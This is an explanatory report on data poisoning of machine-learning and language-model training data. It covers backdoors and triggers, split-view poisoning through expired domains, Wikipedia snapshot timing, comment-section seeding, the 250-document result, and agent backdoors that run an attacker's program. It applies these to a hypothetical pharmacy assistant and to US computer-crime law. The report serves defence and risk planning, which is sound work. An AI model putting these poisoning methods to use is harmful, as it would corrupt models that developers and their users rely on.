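# Adapting security frameworks to attacks on machine learning training data

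## Data poisoning and the assumptions behind security frameworks

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to alter how a machine learning model behaves. Training data is the set of examples from which a model learns its behaviour, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Anyone who can alter the data can therefore alter the model. This often takes no break-in, because organisations that train models gather much of their data from public web pages, outside vendors and their own users.

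*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The report is the current edition of the attack taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. Organisations manage most risks to their computers with security frameworks, which are published sets of goals, procedures and controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as a limit on who may change a file. These frameworks were developed for conventional software, whose behaviour comes from code that somebody wrote.

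### How data enters a model

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, known as its parameters or weights. Training is the process that sets them. An algorithm feeds an example through the model, measures how far the output lies from the desired one (the "loss"), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this across the dataset. The quantity it tries to minimise is a sum with one term for each example. Once an attacker has slipped examples in, the sum has two parts:

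total loss = Σ loss(clean examples) + Σ loss(poisoned examples)

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes the attacker's task as one optimisation nested inside another. The attacker looks for poisoned examples that will lead the developer's own training, run honestly on the mix of clean and poisoned data, to parameters that give the output the attacker wants. Nothing in the training arithmetic marks which terms come from the clean data and which from the poisoned data.

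Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, receive training data at three stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns general patterns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of unlabelled text, typically from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. No staff could read that much, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies this scale as the reason malicious text can enter training unnoticed.

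Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset suited to a particular task or domain. For a chatbot, this dataset usually includes questions paired with ideal answers. The data is higher in quality than raw web text, but outsiders often supply it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) names crowdsourcing and open-source communities as the usual sources and notes that their contributions are hard to vet.

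The third stage is feedback. A developer may simply add users' corrections to the next round of training. In a more elaborate method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Attackers have already targeted systems that keep learning from their users. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it less than a day later, after users had taught it to make offensive statements. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attackers in these cases acted after release and relied on the developers to keep updating the systems.

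A hypothetical company offers pharmacy staff an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The company downloaded a model that another organisation had pre-trained, and fine-tunes it on 10 million pages scraped from the web and a labelled dataset of questions and answers bought from a vendor. Pharmacy staff can correct answers they think are wrong, and every week the company trains the model on the new corrections. Four sets of data therefore shape the assistant's answers, including the pre-training data, which the company has never seen.

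### What an attacker can aim at

Computer security has three classic goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read data. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered data or a system, and availability means that legitimate users can reach a working system when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on machine learning by the goal they violate, though they say "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" and add a category, enabling misuse, for models that generate text or images. Poisoning mainly threatens availability and integrity, in three ways.

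General degradation is an attack on availability because it makes the model worse at everything until nobody can use it. Against a spam filter, an attacker can send junk mail full of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter then learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate messages. At the pharmacy company, an attacker could use enough bad pages about dosage to make the assistant unreliable on every drug. Developers can usually detect this kind of attack because standard accuracy measures drop sharply.

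Targeted poisoning violates integrity. It changes the output only for a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. The assistant might answer correctly about thousands of medicines but wrongly deny a dangerous interaction between two of them. An attacker who controls the labels may need only a handful of examples carrying the false answer. Researchers have mostly studied the harder "clean-label" case, in which the attacker can alter the examples but somebody else labels them. Overall accuracy hardly changes in either case, and Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

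A backdoor, also a violation of integrity, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first attack of this type, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. For the pharmacy assistant, the trigger could be an odd product code, and the planted behaviour could be to leave out the maximum dose. The attacker may type the trigger personally or choose a word that staff would use in good faith.

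Testing tends to miss backdoors because testers use ordinary inputs. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a missile whose camera system learns from images of houses that an attacker has labelled as fighter planes. A good test set would expose this error, but not if the attacker poisons only images of houses with white crosses on their doors and the test set contains no such houses. The attacker can later paint the crosses to trigger the error. The number of poisoned examples need not be large either, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports in its title.

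The names for these aims vary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses the same three-way division as NIST's taxonomy but calls availability poisoning "indiscriminate" poisoning. OWASP calls it "sabotage" and treats targeted poisoning and backdoors as a single category. When comparing frameworks, it helps to check what each one means by "targeted", since NIST's targeted poisoning needs no trigger.

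It is less clear how likely these attacks are outside a laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, and they document few incidents, which involved Tay, Gmail and a malware-scanning service called VirusTotal. Yet they also write that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. Both statements can be true if the difficulty depends on the pipeline. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own closed records is harder to attack than the pharmacy company, which takes in web pages and weekly corrections.

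### Attacks on a finished model

Several attacks resemble poisoning but do not change the model's parameters. In prompt injection, an attacker writes input that overrides the instructions the application's designer gave the model. Indirect prompt injection works through a third party's material. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents while the application runs and adds them to the model's input, so an attacker who can edit such a document can plant instructions or falsehoods in it. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, may also keep a long-term memory that an attacker can corrupt.

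The difference matters most for repair. Suppose the pharmacy assistant looks up a falsified drug leaflet while answering a question. Once the company removes the leaflet from its collection, later answers no longer draw on it. If the same leaflet was among the 10 million pages used for fine-tuning, removing it does not change the model already in service, whose parameters still carry whatever effect the leaflet had. A single web page can do both kinds of damage.

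Sources disagree on whether data poisoning includes corrupting the documents a model retrieves. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, limit the term to the training stage and class corruption of a retrieval collection as indirect prompt injection. OWASP's guidance counts both as data poisoning, arguing that retrieved documents steer the model's behaviour much as training data does and so need the same protection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, also covered embedding data, the numerical representations of text that retrieval systems search. The 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in embeddings, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) groups attacks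 on an agent's memory with poisoning after pre-training. OWASP's argument is sound for protection, since access limits and integrity checks help with both training data and retrieved documents. NIST's narrower definition is more useful for planning a response, because the remedies differ so much.

Model poisoning is more closely related to data poisoning. The attacker changes the parameters or the training process directly, or publishes a model that already contains a fault. The pharmacy company is exposed through the model it downloaded, and its own fine-tuning may not remove the fault. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

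### Four assumptions from conventional software

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) is a typical security framework. It lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as sound identity management and access control, under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and lets the organisation choose how to achieve them. NIST intends these outcomes to apply to AI systems as well. The difficulty lies in the usual methods of achieving them, which security staff developed for conventional software and which tend to rest on four assumptions.

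**The system has a boundary.** Firewalls, passwords and encryption keep the outside world out, so staff can concentrate on the places where something might cross. But Goldblum and colleagues observe that dataset creators "often invite the outside world in". Poisoning strains the assumption because an attacker can alter a page outside the boundary and wait for the developer to bring it in. Often the data isn't even stored in one place that could be protected. Vassilev and colleagues describe large data repositories as lists of labels and links to other people's servers, which hold the samples themselves. Any of the pharmacy company's 10 million pages could have changed before its scraper arrived, and the company had no control over those changes.

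**Security frameworks assume that the people who change a system are identified.** In a conventional project, every code change is logged under an account that belongs to a person. Training data can be changed by people the developer cannot name, or by people who have full permission to contribute. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive manipulation, in which an outsider places corrupted data on the web for bots to collect, from active manipulation, in which the outsider sends samples directly to a system that accepts them, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. The company is exposed to passive manipulation through the pages it scrapes and to active manipulation through its correction form. Requiring staff to log in before they submit a correction would identify who submitted it, but a valid login is not evidence that the correction is true.

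**Data is separate from instructions.** Engineers review, test and sign code because it determines what a program does, and they check the files it processes less strictly. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) identifies the blurring of the line between code and data as a challenge peculiar to AI. Since a model learns its behaviour from its training data, a poisoned dataset can change that behaviour without any change to the code that reviewers see. Conventional software can also mistake data for instructions. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, the attacker types a command into a field meant for data. A programmer can remove that defect, but learning behaviour from data is a model's purpose.

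Security frameworks assume that a fault can be located and patched. In a conventional program, an engineer can usually trace a fault to particular lines, rewrite them and distribute the correction. Poisoning has a diffuse effect on parameters that a human reader can't interpret, and OWASP notes that "there is no code to review in a model to look for backdoors". Tracing a model back to its origins is also hard. Booth and colleagues note that developers can track versions of the source code by normal methods, but that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, where the tracking of collection and processing becomes incomplete. In the worst case, the model has to be retrained from scratch, a possibility that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* raises for poisoned pre-training data. The pharmacy company could repeat its own fine-tuning on a cleaned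 dataset. But if the poison came with the downloaded model, the company doesn't have the original data and probably lacks the computing power to retrain it.

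## Finding who can change the training data, and how little change is enough

A company that wants to protect its training data has to find out who can change it. Most of these people work elsewhere, so the staff list is little help. The company can trace each dataset back from the file that the training program reads to the people who wrote the content. At each step, it should ask who could add, alter or remove an example, and whether anyone would notice.

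The pharmacy company's engineers can edit the stored copy of any of its 10 million scraped pages, but people outside the company could also have changed a page before it was scraped. The website's owner could have edited it, and visitors could have added comments. If the owner had stopped paying for the web address, a stranger could have bought it and put up something else.

The same exercise on the usual kinds of training data produces seven routes. The right-hand column covers only the ordinary rules of a website, contract or workplace, not whether the law treats an act as unauthorised access.

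| Route | What an attacker needs | Does the attacker break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, or a comment form on somebody else's | Not by publishing on their own site; automated comments usually break the host's terms |
| Datasets distributed as lists of links | Money to buy expired web addresses that appear on the list | Not by buying the address |
| Snapshots of editable sites | The ability to edit, often without an account | Yes, the site's rules against vandalism |
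| Labelling contractors | A job at the labelling firm, or influence over someone who has one | Yes, the contract |
| User feedback | Access to the product | Perhaps the terms of use, if they mention false feedback |
| Downloaded models | Somewhere to publish a model that others will adopt | Perhaps the host's terms |
| Insiders | The permissions they already hold | Yes, the employer's rules, though they bypass no technical barrier |

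### Pages that change before the developer downloads them

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could insert poisoned data. They examined ten image datasets and, separately, the public copies of Wikipedia, and found a way to do so in both cases.

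The image datasets were lists of links with captions, since storage costs, privacy and copyright deter maintainers from publishing the images themselves. Developers download the images from the links, sometimes years after the maintainers looked at them. But registrars only lease domains (the names of websites), and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the lease and decide what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

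At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million captioned images. Older lists had a larger share of images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, released in 2010, and 0.71% for LAION-400M, released in 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

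To learn whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They then trained a model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, without changing any captions. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a filter reject a chosen image as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

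They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The one match they found belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

The Wikipedia attack requires control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead publishes complete copies, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before then keeps the vandalised text permanently. The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined those predictions with records of how fast editors undo bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles.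 For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits to test this, and they concede that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

The maintainers of six of the datasets responded by publishing a hash for each image (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), and the most popular download tool can now check these hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing weakness. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

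### Publishing for the crawler

An attacker who can't predict which pages a developer will collect can write on a great many of them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI worked out the odds for comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers rely, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted false comments into saved copies of such pages, so that no real site was affected, and ran the copies through the software that one open-source project uses to prepare training text. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the comments. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

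0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers tried online advertisements as an alternative, but these failed completely because their text appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The 0.13% is uncertain because it comes from a single set of filters and a saved page doesn't show every defence a site has against spam.

The best-known case of mass publication is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believed the network's real audience was chatbots. It is much less clear whether the network has changed what any model learned. A chatbot can repeat a Pravda claim because the model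 absorbed it in training or because the chatbot found it through a live web search. A link to a Pravda page in the answer suggests that the claim came from search.

NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing the full set, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Its own citations of Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered, and it concludes that gaps in reliable information explain the problem better than manipulation does. This is persuasive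 for live search but settles little about training, because these chatbots can search the web and the audit had no way to test the models alone. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) has the same limitation, because it also reports what chatbots cite.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers who use the archive may still filter these pages out. The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned from them, because the training data of the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed. They tested older material instead. When given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by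 RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Yet the model reproduced nothing from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The RT result is good evidence that state propaganda has entered a model's training data, so DFRLab's broader statement that "LLM training data has already been compromised" is true of RT. For Pravda, the evidence shows only that its pages are in Common Crawl.

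### People who already have permission

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of poisoning through feedback, but a weaker one than its fame suggests. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) noted that users had reportedly produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Other tweets were Tay's own, and Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, so outsiders can't say how much of the behaviour came from training. Tay does show that strangers will organise to abuse a learning system within hours of its release, using only the chat window.

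Labelling contractors have more influence per example than anyone who publishes on the web, because they write the answers the model is supposed to give. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* raises the possibility that an attacker could infiltrate a labelling firm, and adds that the feasibility of this is "less well studied".

Someone who publishes a model can alter its weights directly, without touching the training data, which is called model poisoning. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false medical facts. They checked 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Any company that downloads the altered model gets the false facts with it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning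 Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on public pre-trained models because training one from scratch takes so much computing power.

There is little public evidence about insiders. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain datasets are honest. In the best-known case of insider sabotage, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. Press reports described tampering with code rather than training data, but an employee with that much access could presumably have altered the data too.

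### How few documents are enough

Until recently, researchers measured poisoned data as a share of the training data, and 0.1% was a common figure. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would then need 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published that experiment in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger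 phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

The experiment measured the attack's success by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no better protected than the smallest, although it had read over 20 times as much clean text.

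A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it doesn't make the model unlearn the response. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution of the poisoned examples. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

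The 250-document result has important limits. Nobody showed that 250 documents can plant a false dose or any other subtle behaviour in pre-training. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, where the trigger made the model switch to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also inserted the documents directly, so the experiment did not test whether an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters. DFRLab overstates the result when it says that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" and highly capable models. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with the 405 billion in the model DFRLab itself tested.

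*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills some of these gaps by testing whether a harmful behaviour survives later training on clean data. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program, and a prompt counted as a success if the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With the rare string and 2,500 documents, ten times the famous 250, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. If each behaviour does need a fixed number of documents, that number can evidently vary widely between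 behaviours.

The effect of a small change also depends on the attacker's aim. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier finding that poisoning 0.1% of pre-training data had effects that measurably persisted through later training when the aim was to disable the model, shift its beliefs or steal its prompts. The effects of attempts to switch off its safety training persisted less strongly.

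Results conflict on whether larger models keep more of a planted effect. The comment-section researchers also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of training tokens, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) became 11.2 percentage points more likely to prefer the favoured company. After ordinary instruction tuning with clean data, the difference shrank to 2.3 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas in the experiment with agents, larger models kept more of it. This may be because clean fine-tuning data never includes the agents' trigger and so leaves the planted link intact, while general conversation can change how a model talks about companies. Neither group tested this explanation.

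*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, is the closest match to the pharmacy company's situation. Its researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training set, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8% while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The increase is modest, but the attack used no trigger, so an ordinary question could produce a false answer.

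According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms for depression, stroke and blood pressure are the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. A false statement about a rarely mentioned medicine therefore competes with few true ones. For this kind of attack, the poisoned share of pages about that medicine is probably a better guide to the risk than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

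### Why a count and a percentage call for different defences

At the pharmacy company, 250 pages out of 10 million is 0.0025%. Whether that should worry anyone depends on which measure governs the attack.

Suppose first that an attacker needs a fixed share, say 0.1%, which here means 10,000 pages. The company can then protect itself by adding clean data, because doubling the dataset doubles the attacker's work. Spot checks are useful too. If a share *p* of the pages is poisoned and staff read *n* pages at random, the chance that they come across at least one bad page is

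1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1%, reading 3,000 pages gives a 95% chance.

If a fixed count of 250 poisoned pages is enough, staff who read the same 3,000 pages have about a 7% chance of seeing one, and they would have to read about 120,000 to reach 95%. They would also have to recognise it. Adding clean data no longer helps, and each new source brings in more people who could contribute the 250. Filters have to be close to perfect, since an attacker can get past one that removes 90% of poisoned pages by submitting 2,500 instead of 250. It does help to limit how much any single website, account or contractor can contribute, and to scrutinise small sources as closely as large ones.

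The routes also look different when measured by number of documents instead of percentage. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training set whose filters the comment-section researchers used, but 6.5% of English Wikipedia is about 400,000 articles. For comments, at an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to try only about 6,300, on the same figures, and software can post that many comments.

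Counting documents is the wrong approach for general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way and measured how much worse they predicted ordinary text. The loss of quality followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts that *a* equals 2. A little poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε, and because the clean model is at the lowest point of its loss, a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. They attribute this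 to data in which rare examples carry much of the information. Whatever the exponent, dilution reduces this kind of damage, so a company that worries about both general degradation and backdoors has reason to track both the share and the number of poisoned examples.

### Ranking the pharmacy company's routes

No published experiment matches the company's set-up, fine-tuning somebody else's model on 10 million pages, so the figure of 250 is a planning assumption. The ranking below is a judgement based on how easily an attacker could get in, how much effect each poisoned example would have and how hard the damage would be to undo.

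The weekly corrections come first. Anyone with a staff login can submit one and write the exact answer that the model will learn. Weekly retraining also lets an attacker see the result of each attempt and adjust the next. Five accounts that each submit ten false corrections a week would reach 250 in five weeks without any account looking unusually busy.

The scraped pages come second. They are open to far more people than the correction form, but an attacker has to guess which pages the company will collect, and most of what the attacker plants will probably not reach the training data. The danger is greatest for rarely discussed medicines. It would rise sharply if the company worked from a published list of links, because an attacker could look up which addresses had expired.

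The purchased set of questions and answers ranks third. Fewer people can change it, and they would break a contract by tampering with it, although each of them has as much control over an answer as a user who submits a correction. If the vendor relies on anonymous crowd workers, the purchased set should rank second.

The downloaded model ranks fourth on likelihood, provided it came from an established developer and the company verified that the file was genuine. It would rank first on severity, because the company could not repair it by retraining. A copy of uncertain origin from a model-sharing site should go to the top of the list.

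Insiders come last because they are few, the company knows who they are, and there are few recorded cases of insiders poisoning data. They would need the least effort, though, because an engineer who can edit the stored pages could add 250 poisoned pages in an afternoon.

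## Deciding whether a poisoning attack is unauthorised access

The person best placed to poison the pharmacy company's assistant has a valid staff login and a form through which the company invites corrections. Submitting false corrections is an attack, but it is much less certain that it is unauthorised access in law. This affects whether the company can go to the police or sue, or can only close the account.

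Three questions, asked in order, sort most cases:

1. Did the attacker bypass a barrier, such as a password, a block on an account or a folder reserved for other staff?
2. If not, did the attacker misuse a channel that was open to them, such as a feedback form or an "edit" button?
3. Did the attacker intend to damage data or a system, and do so without permission?

A poisoning attack is usually unauthorised access if the attacker bypassed a barrier, but usually not, at least in the United States, if they misused an open channel. Misusing an open channel may still be a separate offence of causing damage, so damage is worth considering in every case.

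### Access and damage in US law

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. Two of its offences are most relevant to poisoning.

A person commits the access offence in section 1030(a)(2) by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by going beyond the access they have, and thereby obtaining information. Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" to cover someone who uses permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The offence requires the attacker to obtain information, even though the word "alter" seems to suit poisoning. An attacker who only adds examples to a dataset may therefore fall outside it, although anyone who logs in to a company's system is likely to see some information there.

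Section 1030(a)(5)(A), the damage offence, applies to a person who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Damage means any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of information, data, programs or systems. Almost any computer with an internet connection counts as protected. The offence doesn't require unauthorised access, so it fits poisoning more naturally than offences that do.

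Prosecutors have less to prove where the attacker did break in, because two neighbouring provisions punish damage that results from unauthorised access. One requires only recklessness about the damage, and the other, a lesser offence, requires only that the access led to damage and loss.

A first conviction for intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if the attack caused one of a list of harms, and generally up to one year otherwise. The list includes losses of at least $5,000 within a year and actual or potential impairment of anyone's medical care. Poisoning a medicines assistant could therefore carry the ten-year maximum even if no patient came to harm. The maximum is life in prison if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

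In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied both offences to eight kinds of attack on machine learning. They imagined a paying user of an online service who has no direct access to the training data and has accepted terms modelled on Google's, which forbid interfering with or disrupting the service. The user poisons the model through feedback that the service adds to its training data.

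At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed authorised access. Four read the phrase broadly, to cover users with an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or terms of service. Three read it narrowly and required the user to get past a technological barrier. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that poisoning was probably not an access offence on the narrow reading, because giving feedback doesn't bypass a barrier. On the broad reading it might be one, because it disrupts the service in violation of the terms.

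They thought poisoning was likely to violate the damage offence under any interpretation, since corrupted training impairs the system's integrity or availability. They reached the opposite conclusion about evasion, in which an attacker fools a finished model with a carefully altered input, because this does not change the system. An earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), claimed only that a poisoning attack "could plausibly be a violation" of the act.

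### What Van Buren changed

The Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement about access a year later. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and the appeals court, which followed the broad reading, upheld the conviction.

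In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), six of the nine justices sided with the sergeant. Much of the opinion depends on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The majority read "so" as referring to the only method the definition had mentioned, using a computer that the person may access. Under this reading, an employee who may open Folder Y does not commit a violation by taking a file from it for a bad reason, but does by taking a file from Folder X, which is closed to that employee. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It added that the government's reading would turn millions of people into criminals for things like sending a personal email from a work computer.

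Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted this outcome, which removes most of the basis for calling feedback poisoning an access offence. A pharmacist who is allowed to use the correction form doesn't exceed that access by using it for sabotage. The same should be true of an engineer who is allowed to edit the stored web pages, since the definition treats altering information the same way as obtaining it. The Third Circuit (2025) has said that an employee has authorisation when her employer gives her permission to use the computer.

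In a footnote, the justices declined to decide whether only technological limits can close a gate, or whether contracts and policies can too. A commentary in Lawfare interprets the opinion to mean that breaking terms of service is not a crime under the act, but concedes that the Court didn't explain clearly what counts as a closed gate. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that it is also unclear whether a cease-and-desist letter can close a gate, but predicts that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly.

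In a 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit held a defendant liable for continuing to send automated messages to Facebook's users after Facebook had sent him a letter demanding that he stop. If the pharmacy company catches a user submitting false corrections, a warning letter may or may not make the user's later access unauthorised. Disabling the account almost certainly does. If the user then comes back through a colleague's login, the company has a much simpler case.

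### Damage done through an open channel

*Van Buren* concerned access, and the Court did not decide when damage is unauthorised. The most useful decision on that question is the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017). Thomas managed IT for the software company ClickMotive and had full access to its network. Over one weekend, angry that the company had dismissed a friend, he deleted backups, as well as pages from an internal wiki that staff used to solve computer problems. He also entered false contact details for colleagues so that they would miss automatic warnings. Repairing the damage cost more than $130,000.

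Thomas argued that he had authorisation to damage the system because his job included deleting files. The judges rejected this and upheld his conviction. They explained that "without authorization" in the damage offence describes the damage, not the access, so the crime is intentionally damaging a system without permission for "that particular act of damage". ClickMotive had no specific rule against deleting backups or wiki pages, but the judges suggested using the "expected norms of intended use" to decide what an employee has permission to do.

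The false contact details closely resemble poisoned data. A person with permission to enter data entered false data so that an automated system would fail. The company that runs the correction form could argue that its users, too, have permission to submit corrections, but not ones they know to be false.

There are reasons for caution, though. Thomas also did cruder things that weekend, and the judges did not rule on the false entries separately. They assumed a broad meaning of "damage" because the government had conceded the point. The phrase about expected norms comes from an older access case, and courts may give it less weight after *Van Buren*.

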